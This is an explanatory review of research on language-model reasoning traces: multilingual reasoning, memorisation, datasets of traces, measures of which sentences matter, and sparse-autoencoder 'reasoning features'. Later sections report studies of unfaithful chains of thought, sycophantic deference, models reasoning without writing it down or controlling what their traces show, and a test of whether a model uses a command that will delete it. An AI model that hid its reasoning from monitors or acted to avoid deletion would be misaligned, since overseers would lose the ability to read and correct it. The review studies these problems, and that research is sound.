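This is weaker evidence than it seems. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so the ranks are only for the answer's first digit, which many wrong answers share. The model also has to produce the same digit in every language, so the curves for the last layers are bound to look alike. Tracking the rank of a wrong digit as well would help show whether the curves reflect the answer or only that the model is about to write a number.

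The second test used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activations x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

At each cut, the team compared the activation at the last token of the trace with the activation at the same point in the English trace for the same problem. Activations for German, Chinese and Russian were closer to English than those for Japanese, Telugu and Swahili. German was nearly as close to English on problems the model got wrong as on problems it got right, while Thai was closer when the model was right. Swahili was less like English and relatively more like the other languages, whether the model was right or wrong.

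The team infers from this that reasoning in other languages converges on a pathway centred on English, especially for languages with a lot of training text. But similar activations can accompany different computations. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one that indicates mathematical working and one that holds an intermediate result. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) hold opposite results, yet their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. The similarity to English may come from the subject and style of the text, which would also fit the finding that it is almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

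The test also doesn't show that English is central. Similarity is symmetric, so a high similarity between German and English doesn't show which of the two is more central. The team compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages. But German's average includes Swahili and Telugu, so its similarity to Spanish might well be above that average too. Using every language in turn as the reference would be a fairer test.

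Forcing a model to write in Swahili on an AIME problem, when it would normally switch to English, may change its activations along with its accuracy. This matters less for the 32B model on MGSM, where it usually keeps to the requested language anyway.

Activation patching could test the claim more directly. Suppose the English cookie problem has 16 people and the German one has 12, giving answers of 6 and 8. If patching an activation from the English run into the German run changed the German answer from 8 to 6, that activation would contain a result, or the number of people, in a form the German computation can use. This would be good evidence for a shared mechanism, but it would not show that the mechanism is English-based.

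### Recall or calculation?

A model that answers without a trace may have memorized the problem. The risk is considerable because MGSM is public, and there is separate evidence that Qwen2.5 models were trained on public test problems. Liu and colleagues therefore took the MGSM problems that each model could solve without a trace in ten attempts and altered them in two ways.

In the first test they changed one number slightly, which should change the answer, and counted how often the model still gave the old one. In the second they had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword the problem with the same numbers, which should leave the answer alone. The results for the 32B model, in percent, were:

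| | English | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number changed, old answer given, no trace | 32 | 47 | 37 |
| Number changed, old answer given, new trace | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| Reworded, correct answer, no trace | 81 | 85 | 83 |
| Reworded, correct answer, new trace | 99 | 98 | 92 |

The team concludes that the models remember some answers but mostly calculate. The figures support the claim about memory better than the claim about calculation, because the number test counts old answers rather than correct new ones. A model that answered at random would do very well on it.

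However, not every old answer is a sign of memory. About 10% of the changes left the correct answer the same, and a model that only estimates the result may give the old answer by chance in one of its ten attempts. The rate with a new trace roughly indicates how often this happens, since the model can then recalculate. By that estimate, memory accounts for perhaps 12 points in English and 15 in Swahili.

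The rewording test doesn't include new attempts at the original wording for comparison. A model that solves a problem only occasionally can pass the screen of ten attempts by luck and then fail the next ten, so some failures on reworded problems are due to chance. A model that succeeds may still have recognised the problem from its numbers and story, which stay the same.

### Failures to understand the question

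A simpler explanation for poor results in Swahili is that the model doesn't understand the question. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* by beginning the reasoning trace with a correct English translation of the problem. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili on the easiest level of PolyMath from 29.3% to 88.0%, compared with 96.5% in English without help.

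They divided the gap between Swahili and English into three parts. One is due to misunderstanding, one to errors in copying the answer from the trace into the final response, and the remainder goes to reasoning. To isolate copying errors, they graded the answer in the trace instead of the final response. The part due to misunderstanding is

U = ½ [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]

where S₀ is the ordinary accuracy, S_U the accuracy with a translation, S_T the accuracy when grading the trace, and S_UT the accuracy with both. For Swahili,

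U = ½ [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] ≈ 59 points

Misunderstanding accounts for 87% of the 67-point gap, copying errors for about 2 points, and reasoning for the remaining 6 points. The pattern holds on PolyMath's contest problems, where a translation raised Swahili accuracy from 28.8% to 50.4%, compared with 53.9% in English. Across ten languages and five models, reasoning scores also correlated closely with how well each model translated the language into English (r = 0.95).

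The English "translation" of an MGSM problem is the original GSM8K text, which the model may have seen in training, so part of the gain could come from recognising it. Qwen3-4B also wrote its traces mostly in English, so although the result shows that the model has trouble reading Swahili, it provides little evidence about reasoning in Swahili.

Lim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?*, have data that come closer to this. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to reason and answer in Swahili, and scored only the responses that did. On MGSM, the model got 16.0% right when the questions were in Swahili and 63.1% when Google Translate had translated them into English, so most of the problem was again in reading the question. When the model answered the English questions in Spanish, it got 84.3%. The questions were in English both times, so the 21-point difference must have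 to do with working in Swahili. For the 72B model, the difference was only 6 points.

Enevoldsen and colleagues argue that difficulty parsing the question explains only part of the performance gap between languages. Their templates include every calculation in the solution, so they could check whether a model's response contained the right inputs, intermediate results and final answer. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the amount of web text in a language multiplied the odds of success by 1.4 for inputs, 1.6 for intermediate results and 2.2 for final answers. The gap therefore grows as the solution proceeds.

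This contradicts Kang and colleagues less than it might appear to. One misread sentence at the start can spoil every later step, so a gap that begins with misunderstanding would also grow. Some of the final gap comes from formatting, because a response without a readable answer counted as wrong, and models put their answer in the required box 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi. The two studies share only English, German, Arabic and Japanese. Enevoldsen and colleagues didn't include Swahili or Telugu, the languages where translations helped Qwen3-4B most.

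These findings suggest adding a condition to Liu and colleagues' latent-reasoning study, in which the models get an English translation of each Swahili problem and no reasoning trace. The Swahili scores may be low because the models can't read the problems, in which case the translation should raise them. If it didn't, the case for weaker latent reasoning in Swahili would be much stronger.

### What do successful traces have in common?

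Ki and colleagues approached the gap from the traces themselves. They measured 16 features of traces in ten languages from four open-weight reasoning models, using MGSM-Rev2 and multilingual AIME. The features include the number of steps, the share of steps that check earlier work, and the similarity of the text to the model's English trace for the same problem. For each feature, model and language, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether the answer is correct, and reported

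ΔAcc = P(correct | z = +1) − P(correct | z = −1)

where z is the feature's value in standard deviations from its mean. If traces with little checking had a predicted accuracy of 60% and traces with a lot of checking had 75%, ΔAcc would be 15 points.

Most features were associated with higher accuracy, but the association varied a lot in strength between languages and reversed in some. The number of steps made almost no difference. Traces that resembled the English trace tended to be right more often. This may not be evidence of an English-centred pathway, because correct solutions to the same problem usually contain the same steps, so the resemblance may be a result of correctness rather than a cause.

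Ki and colleagues also tried using the features to choose among 32 traces for each problem. Picking the trace most similar to English worked fairly well but wasn't always best. Lim and colleagues gave models short outlines of a problem's structure before the reasoning began. English outlines helped slightly on average, especially with small models and languages such as Swahili, but no language was best everywhere. Developers who reward a model for reasoning as it does in English may therefore penalise some traces that work.

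The study also trained sparse autoencoders on a separate language model's numerical summaries of the traces' text, not on the reasoning models' activations. The features it found describe the text of successful traces. Finding out whether the models compute anything corresponding to those features would require activations recorded while a model writes or reads the traces.

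## Where do datasets of reasoning traces come from, and what do they record?

Researchers can get reasoning traces from people, from the model they are studying, or from another model. A model's activations on a trace include the ones that produced the text only if the model generated the trace itself. Otherwise, they show only how the model processes the text.

### Solutions and labels by people

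The reference solutions in GSM8K and MATH are reasoning traces only in a loose sense. Their writers left out the false starts, so the solutions contain hardly any backtracking. Think-aloud recordings, in which people talk while they solve a problem, keep more of these false starts. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,346 human think-aloud traces, about 45 for each of 30 problems, with traces from models.

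*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced MATH-500 and PRM800K, the best-known set of human labels on steps written by a model. People read about 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for MATH problems, and marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral until they reached the first mistake. OpenAI used the resulting labels, about 800,000 in total, to train a model that grades steps.

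PRM800K is now mainly of historical interest for research on models' internal computations. Its solutions were generated by GPT-4, whose weights aren't public, so outsiders can't record the activations that produced them. The solutions are also short and orderly compared with what reasoning models write today, and the labels show whether each step is right, not whether the answer depended on it.

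Human labels are expensive, so later datasets often use substitutes. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of how to locate failures in long traces, mentions two: repeated continuations, and scores computed from a model's activations. To label a step by repeated continuations, researchers cut the trace after that step, have a model finish it many times, and see how often it reaches the right answer. A faulty step can therefore get a good label if the model recovers from it often enough. In Bogdan and colleagues' base-16 problem, for example, the model sometimes recovers from its faulty start.

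A probe that learns to predict labels computed from activations may only recover the formula behind the labels. According to *ARBOR*, none of the existing labels records how a step depends on earlier steps.

### Traces collected from models

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues built s1K in 2025 to train a reasoning model on very few examples. It has 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, with traces from Google's Gemini. The updated version, s1K-1.1, adds traces from DeepSeek-R1 for the same questions, so a researcher can compare traces from different models on the same problem. Some traces end in a wrong answer, so anyone who wants only successful reasoning has to filter those out.

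Collections like this may become harder to make from the strongest proprietary models, because other developers can use traces to train rival models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) has a section on the importance of protecting exact reasoning traces.

The model traces in *Cognitive Foundations* form a much larger corpus, about 192,000 in all, from 18 models that work with text, images or audio. Li and colleagues searched them for 28 "cognitive elements", such as verification, backtracking and breaking a problem into parts. Nearly every element that people use also appears in the models' traces, but the models use them differently. When people go wrong, their traces become incoherent and include more remarks about what they do and don't know, whereas models' incorrect traces stay highly coherent. Models also tend to start building a solution before they have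 worked out what the problem involves, while successful traces by both people and models first identify the relevant features.

Some of the difference in coherence may come from comparing speech with writing. The evidence about the order of steps is better because the researchers also tested its effect by telling models to follow the pattern of successful traces. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems, though weaker models lost accuracy.

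### Reading a trace and writing one

Suppose R1 makes an arithmetic mistake, writes "Wait" and corrects it, and a researcher runs Qwen3-8B on this trace to find out what leads a model to backtrack. R1 wrote the "Wait", and at the token before it Qwen may well predict "So" instead. Qwen's activations at that token therefore can't show what leads it to backtrack. After "Wait", its activations may reflect that the text has changed direction, so the experiment can show how Qwen processes backtracking that is already in the text.

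If Qwen generated the trace, the activation before "Wait" is the one it used to generate that word. Generating the trace also involves reading it, because a model processes everything it has written so far to produce the next token.

Researchers don't need to save these activations while the model is writing. Later tokens don't affect them, so running the same model on the same text afterwards gives the same values, apart from small rounding differences. The text must match exactly, including the prompt and any markers around the trace, so a dataset that keeps only the question and the trace may not be enough to reproduce them.

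Perplexity is a rough measure of how foreign a trace is to a model. For a trace with tokens t₁ to t_N,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

A model that gives every token a probability of ½ has a perplexity of 2, and lower values mean that the text is more predictable to the model. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it can hide a low probability on the token being studied. Suppose Qwen gives 199 tokens of R1's trace a probability of 0.9 and gives "Wait" a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is 1.15, compared with 1.11 if "Wait" had also had a probability of 0.9. Judged by perplexity, the trace looks close to what Qwen would write, even though Qwen would almost never have written "Wait" at that point, so it is safer to check that word's probability directly.

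In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by having each of three open-weight models write its own traces. They kept 500 to 700 correct responses per model for each of two sets of problems. GPT-5 labelled passages with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deducing something or doing arithmetic. The researchers then used probes to identify the operation from the activations. For Qwen3-8B, the probes ranked a passage with a given label above one without it 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 84.9% for the best classifier that saw only the words, so vocabulary accounts for much of the result.

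The labels are uncertain. Seven people checked 84 passages, three people per passage, and at least two agreed on 81 of them. GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 of the 84 (76%). *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), which analyses the order of steps in traces, points out that such labels describe the visible text rather than what the model is doing. The eight operations also leave out backtracking and checking, and all the traces end in a correct answer, so the results are about ordinary steps in successful solutions.

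### Continuing a trace from every sentence

*Thought Anchors* adds to each trace a record of what the model might have written instead. Its 20 traces include one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten MATH problems. Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the sentences in these traces into eight categories. The table illustrates the categories with invented sentences about the base-16 problem.

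| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | I need to write 66666, a base-16 number, in binary. |
| Plan generation | I'll convert it to decimal first. |
| Fact retrieval | Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits. |
| Active computation | 5 × 4 = 20. |
| Uncertainty management | Wait, that may count a leading zero. |
| Result consolidation | So the decimal value is 419,430, which needs 19 bits. |
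| Self-checking | 419,430 is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so 19 is right. |
| Final answer | The answer is 19. |

About a third of the sentences (32.7%) are active computation. Plan generation makes up 15.5% and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, 14.0%.

An older way to find the important sentences is to stop the model after each one and make it answer immediately. This method favors calculations and underrates plans, because the model has no chance to carry out a plan before answering. In one trace for the base-16 problem, the 13th sentence starts the conversion to decimal, which eventually leads to 19. A model forced to answer right after that sentence hasn't done the conversion, so the sentence looks useless by this measure.

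Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish, 100 times with a sentence S kept and 100 times with a replacement T that it wrote itself. Often T is only a paraphrase of S, which tells us little about what would happen without it. To deal with this, they converted the sentences to vectors and kept only the continuations where the cosine similarity of S and T was below the median for their data, about 0.8. The counterfactual importance of S is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers:

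importance(S) = Σₐ p(a | S replaced) log [ p(a | S replaced) / p(a | S kept) ]

The sum runs over every final answer a, and the result is zero if replacing S makes no difference.

For example, suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of continuations that keep the sentence and 20 in the rest. With a sentence that means something else, it answers 19 only half the time. The importance is

0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

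If 40 of the 100 replacements were paraphrases that also led to 19 in 90% of cases, keeping them would raise the share of 19s after replacement to 66% and lower the importance to 0.21, less than half the original value.

The measure doesn't distinguish sentences that help the model from sentences that mislead it. A sentence that sends the model firmly toward the wrong answer, 20, also gets a high score. The estimates are also noisy. A share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 continuations, and 11 percentage points if only 20 remain after the filter.

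Plan generation and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and active computation. A calculation may score low even when it is essential to the answer, because once the model has a plan, it will usually write that calculation in some form.

### Do the measures agree?

Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention to look for important sentences. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. To check that this was stable, they scored each head on half of the problems and again on the other half, and the scores correlated at 0.67. Receiver heads attend most to sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier work. Disabling receiver heads lowers accuracy more than disabling random heads.

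A third method blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This is meant to measure direct effects, whereas generating new continuations also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between.

The methods agree only modestly. Attention from receiver heads had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by new continuations. The attention-blocking results correlated with the same kind of measurement at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider the attention-blocking correlations substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and the continuations are noisy. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. Still, a correlation of 0.2 is too weak for one method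 to replace another, and two researchers who used different methods to pick the ten most important sentences in a trace could get quite different lists.

The 20 traces contain about 2,900 sentences, but the sentences in a trace depend on each other, and both traces for a problem deal with the same mathematics. The evidence that planning matters in general therefore comes from ten problems. Choosing problems that the model solves only some of the time may also favour planning, because success on such problems often depends on something the model writes along the way, and a change of plan is a good candidate. The study applies its methods to other models, but the main results come from one model.

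The study supports the claims that some sentences have much more influence than others and that forced answers can miss them. It is weaker evidence about how often planning is decisive in other kinds of reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary and mention several difficulties. If either of two sentences is enough to produce the answer, replacing one changes nothing, so both may look unimportant. A sentence's position in the trace affects its receiver-head score, and blocking attention puts the model in a situation that never occurs in normal use.

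### Nine tasks for methods that analyse traces

Low correlations don't reveal which method is right. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released a testbed of nine tasks with known answers, so that researchers can check methods against the facts. They chose tasks on which GPT-5.2, given the text of the trace, does poorly. Five of them are:

| What the method has to determine | Result on out-of-distribution data |
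|---|---|
| Is Qwen3-32B about to stop reasoning? | Probes do well, GPT-5.2 does worse than chance |
| Will Gemma 3 27B, after repeated criticism, use a command that it has been told will delete it? | Linear and sparse-autoencoder probes do best |
| Will the trace make Qwen report higher or lower confidence afterwards? | Every method is near chance |
| Did the user's stated opinion change the answer? | Word frequencies hold up best, most methods fall to chance |
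| Did a hint from a "Stanford professor" change the answer? | Attention probes do best |

To get reliable labels, the researchers ran the model many times. In the first task, they cut a trace short and generated 50 continuations. The label is "yes" if at least 45 continuations end the reasoning 20 to 60 tokens later, and "no" if at least 45 continue it for more than 200 tokens. They discarded the unclear cases. Long traces are more likely to be near their end, so the researchers also balanced the two labels within each band of 500 tokens to keep methods from just measuring length.

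Each task has an in-distribution test, where the training and test data are of the same kind, and an out-of-distribution test, where they differ. The first task always tests methods on mathematical puzzles. Methods train on other puzzles for the in-distribution test, and on material such as chemistry questions and ethical dilemmas for the out-of-distribution test. A method that has only learned the quirks of its training set should do worse on the out-of-distribution test.

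The score for most tasks is

g-mean² = (share of "yes" cases identified) × (share of "no" cases identified)

Coin flips score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A method that always answers "yes" scores 1 × 0 = 0, even though half its answers are right if the classes are balanced. GPT-5.2 almost always answered "yes" on the first task. In the out-of-distribution test, it predicted that the reasoning was about to stop in at least 93% of cases, when the true figure was 50%. Its low score therefore partly reflects a bias toward one answer. When it gave a confidence score instead, it ranked the cases a little better than chance.

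The comparison also included a word-frequency method called TF-IDF. It counts the words in a trace, gives more weight to words that are rare in other traces, and fits a classifier to the result. In the hint task, the ranking of methods changes completely between the two tests:

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |
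| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

With only the first column, we would conclude that reading the text works best.

Probes or word frequencies beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. They had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples for each task, while GPT-5.2 got a description and at most a handful of examples. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the paper on the same testbed, concludes more cautiously that no method is best overall. It uses language models with optimised prompts and also tests an AI agent with interpretability tools. Human reviewers often did no better than chance, and a combination of all the methods beat them on six of seven tasks.

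A method can score well on a task without detecting what the task is meant to test. In the task on users' opinions, traces in which the model deferred to the user also tended to show more uncertainty about the answer throughout. A baseline that measured only this uncertainty ranked a deferring trace above an independent one 83% of the time, even on out-of-distribution data. A probe that scores well on this task may therefore have learned to detect uncertainty rather than deference.

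### What a trace leaves out

A trace that solves the GSM8K cookie problem with the same three steps as the reference solution has a correct answer and steps that validly lead to it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) treats these two properties separately, since a model can reach a correct answer through steps that don't justify it. The trace is also easy to read and leaves out no necessary step, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls legibility and coverage. But if the model remembered the answer from training and wrote the steps anyway, the trace would have all four properties and still not be faithful.

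Pairs of questions can expose some unfaithful traces without access to activations. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) built 4,834 pairs such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, with reasoning about hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. One of these traces included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

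Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias toward yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Changing the order of the names could also change which facts a model recalls, which would produce the same pattern without any hidden reason for the answer. However, probes detected some of this bias in the activations before the reasoning began. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but consistent answers don't prove that a trace is faithful.

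A trace also can't include reasoning that the model never writes down, and models are getting better at reasoning this way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can do more reasoning without a trace when their base model, the version before any fine-tuning, has lower perplexity on text, a sign of better pretraining. Some architecture changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also make models better at controlling what their traces show. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through traces to get harder. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

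According to Redwood Research, models like GPT-5.5 have a 50% success rate, without writing out their reasoning, on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Many school word problems take people less than three minutes, so a recent model's trace for them may describe steps that the model didn't need to write. This makes the trace a less reliable source of labels for what the activations contain.

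A trace that helps a model may be hard for people to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short program-generated traces. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models.

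The researchers then had 100 people, 25 for each type of trace, rate five examples each. People rated R1's traces the least interpretable. On a five-point scale, R1's traces scored 3.46 for whether people understood the reasoning, compared with 4.27 to 4.56 for the other types. R1's traces also scored 4.65 for mental demand, while the others scored less than 3. Each question required only one or two facts from a passage, which put long traces at a disadvantage. The gap might be smaller on an olympiad problem, where the length has a purpose. The questionnaire also asked about "faithfulness", meaning whether the reasoning had gaps or contradicted the passage. Readers can judge that from the text, but not whether the trace matches what the model computed.

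## Do features that respond to reasoning traces track reasoning or its vocabulary?

A sparse autoencoder often has 16,000 or 65,000 features for a single layer, too many to inspect by hand. To find the ones related to reasoning, researchers usually run the model on reasoning traces and on ordinary text, pick the features that are much more active on the traces, and call them "reasoning features". But traces also contain far more words like "wait" and "alternatively", so this method would pick a feature that only detects such words.

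### How studies select the features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, follow the usual method and then test the features it finds. For each text, they record the highest activation that a feature reaches at any token. They compare the average of these peaks on reasoning traces (R) and on other text (NR) using Cohen's d:

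d = (mean_R − mean_NR) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation. If a feature averages 6 on traces and 2 on other text, with a standard deviation of 5, then d is 0.8, which by convention is a large effect. Because only the peak counts, a single "wait" is enough to give a text a high value.

Other studies draw the contrast differently. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, compare runs on GSM8K problems with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. Copying a few features from the runs with the prompt into the runs without it made the correct answer more likely. *Resa* (2025) uses an extreme definition, in which a reasoning feature must be active at both the start and end tokens of a trace and nowhere else in the prompt. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) stays within traces and uses GPT-5 to label each step as reflection, backtracking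 or other.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, had a 7-billion-parameter model solve the same mathematics problems with and without a trace. They then suppressed the three features that were most active overall in the traces. The model's mathematical formatting got worse, and suppressing one of the features made its output longer and more repetitive. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting are tightly coupled. But these features may have more to do with formatting than with reasoning, since the team chose them only for being very active.

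Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, start from a word list. They compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that are much more common in the traces and signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration. Their ReasonScore for a feature is

ReasonScore = p · H^0.7 − q

Here p is the feature's share of all feature activity within a few tokens of the ten words, and q is its share everywhere else. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, so a feature that responds only to "wait" scores poorly. The team inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Because these features were selected for being active around the chosen words, that activity isn't evidence that they represent reasoning.

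### What steering the features does

Researchers often support such labels by steering, or adding a feature's direction to the activations as the model generates text. Galichin and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved by majority vote over four attempts, for three of the features they tested.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average MATH-500 trace, tokens |
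|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 3,600 |

The largest gain on AIME was four of its 30 problems, and it came with slightly shorter traces, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. The gains on MATH-500 are probably overestimates, because the team first tried all 46 features on that dataset and kept mostly the ones that did best. In that first round, only nine of the 46 raised accuracy by half a point or more.

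In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the sentences in traces by behaviour, such as backtracking or expressing uncertainty. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activation over all the traces from the average over the labelled sentences. Adding the resulting direction made a model backtrack or express uncertainty more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Ma and colleagues group this work with studies that used sparse autoencoders, although it didn't use one.

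Steering can't settle whether a feature represents reasoning or its vocabulary. If steering a feature makes the model write "wait" more often, the model may then check its work, because a check usually follows that word in its training text. The steering would change the model's reasoning even if the feature represented only the word.

### Inserting trigger words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

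1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of traces, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. Its activation stays about the same when a paraphrase changes the wording of a trace but keeps the reasoning.

They took traces from s1K-1.1 and from General Inquiry, a collection of questions on many subjects with written reasoning. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. For each combination of model, layer and trace dataset, they selected the 100 features with the highest d as candidates.

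To test the second criterion, they found the tokens in the traces that most strongly activated each candidate and inserted some of them into ordinary text. They put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced other words with them, and also inserted short phrases. They tried eight methods and counted the one with the largest effect, again measured by Cohen's d. The table shows how many candidates fell into each band in four of the configurations.

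| Model and traces | Large (0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22, s1K-1.1 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, layer 19, s1K-1.1 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, s1K-1.1 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13, General Inquiry | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

In Ma and colleagues' 14 main configurations, inserted tokens activated 45 to 90% of the candidate features. Eight more configurations, which add three models and two other ways of ranking features, widen the range to 43 to 96%. Ma and colleagues report the narrower range for all 22.

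These totals include small effects. If activations follow a bell curve, d = 0.2 means that a text with inserted tokens activates the feature more strongly than one without them 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. With 500 texts in each group, a difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that the feature is a word detector. If we count only medium and large effects, the range for the main configurations falls to 29–75%, and the figure for Gemma 2 2B in the table is 8%. The insertion test therefore gives strong evidence about many features in Gemma 3 and much weaker evidence about those in Gemma 2.

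Ma and colleagues also argue that inserted tokens activate features about as strongly as real traces do. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, compared with 558 on real traces. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real traces, so a typical text with inserted tokens still activated the features much less than a typical trace did.

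### Counterexamples written by a language model

In the main configurations, 364 candidate features showed a negligible response to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of them further with Gemini 3 Pro. They gave it the texts that activated each feature most, then had it propose what the feature detects and write two kinds of counterexample. The first is ordinary text that fits the proposed description and should activate the feature, and the second is a paraphrase of a trace that keeps the reasoning but should leave the feature nearly inactive.

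One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on a trace that works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving some away. It was also strongly active on a text about filtering a colony's water supply that uses "I first" and "Next" but contains no problem to solve. It was nearly inactive on a paraphrase of the sticker trace that subtracts 4 from 7 without announcing each step. The feature seems to detect first-person narration of steps.

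None of the 248 features met all three criteria, nor did any tested in the additional configurations. A feature could fail after only three successful counterexamples of each kind, out of up to 50 attempts. If a feature misfired on 10% of such texts, Gemini would have an 89% chance of finding three. But Gemini usually needed at most two rounds, making five attempts of each kind per round, so most of the features probably misfire much more often than that.

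Some of the counterexamples are disputable. In one "non-reasoning" text, the writer looks up the recommended tyre pressure for a car and works out which tyre is low, which is simple reasoning. In another counterexample, a trace in which the model considers which recent advances in AI to mention was rewritten as a statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly, which leaves out the deliberation. Gemini wrote the counterexamples and made the final classifications, so independent human ratings of both would make the result more convincing.

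### Why a sparse autoencoder might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features that respond to cue words. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce each activation accurately, with a penalty for using many features. Suppose that traces share one stable cue, such as "wait", while the rest of their content varies and is spread thinly over many directions. The autoencoder can represent the cue with one strong feature. To represent the varied content, it would need many weak features, most of which would increase the penalty more than they reduced the reconstruction error. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of varied content the autoencoder retains falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

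For example, suppose the cue has size 1 and the varied content also has a total size of about 1, spread over 100 directions with about 0.1 in each. A penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every feature, and sets any feature smaller than 0.2 to zero, reduces the cue to 0.8. This leaves 64% of the cue's squared size and about 1% of the varied content's.

This explains how the problem could arise, but the theorem assumes that the varied content has no main direction of its own. If a model represents backtracking along a single direction regardless of wording, a sparse autoencoder can keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue.

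### What the result leaves open

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction that comes close to tracking reasoning rather than its vocabulary. They averaged activations from 8 to 13 tokens before a model backtracks, usually around the start of the previous sentence. According to the logit lens, the direction doesn't directly make "wait" or "but" more likely. Yet adding it made a reasoning model backtrack more, even when the team computed it from the base model's activations. The base model itself doesn't backtrack when steered this way.

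This is evidence that some such directions do more than produce cue words. However, the team measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm" in the output, after checking that these words were an acceptable proxy. Even random noise raised the share of "wait" somewhat. The direction was also active in a lot of text without backtracking, so it would fail Ma and colleagues' first criterion.

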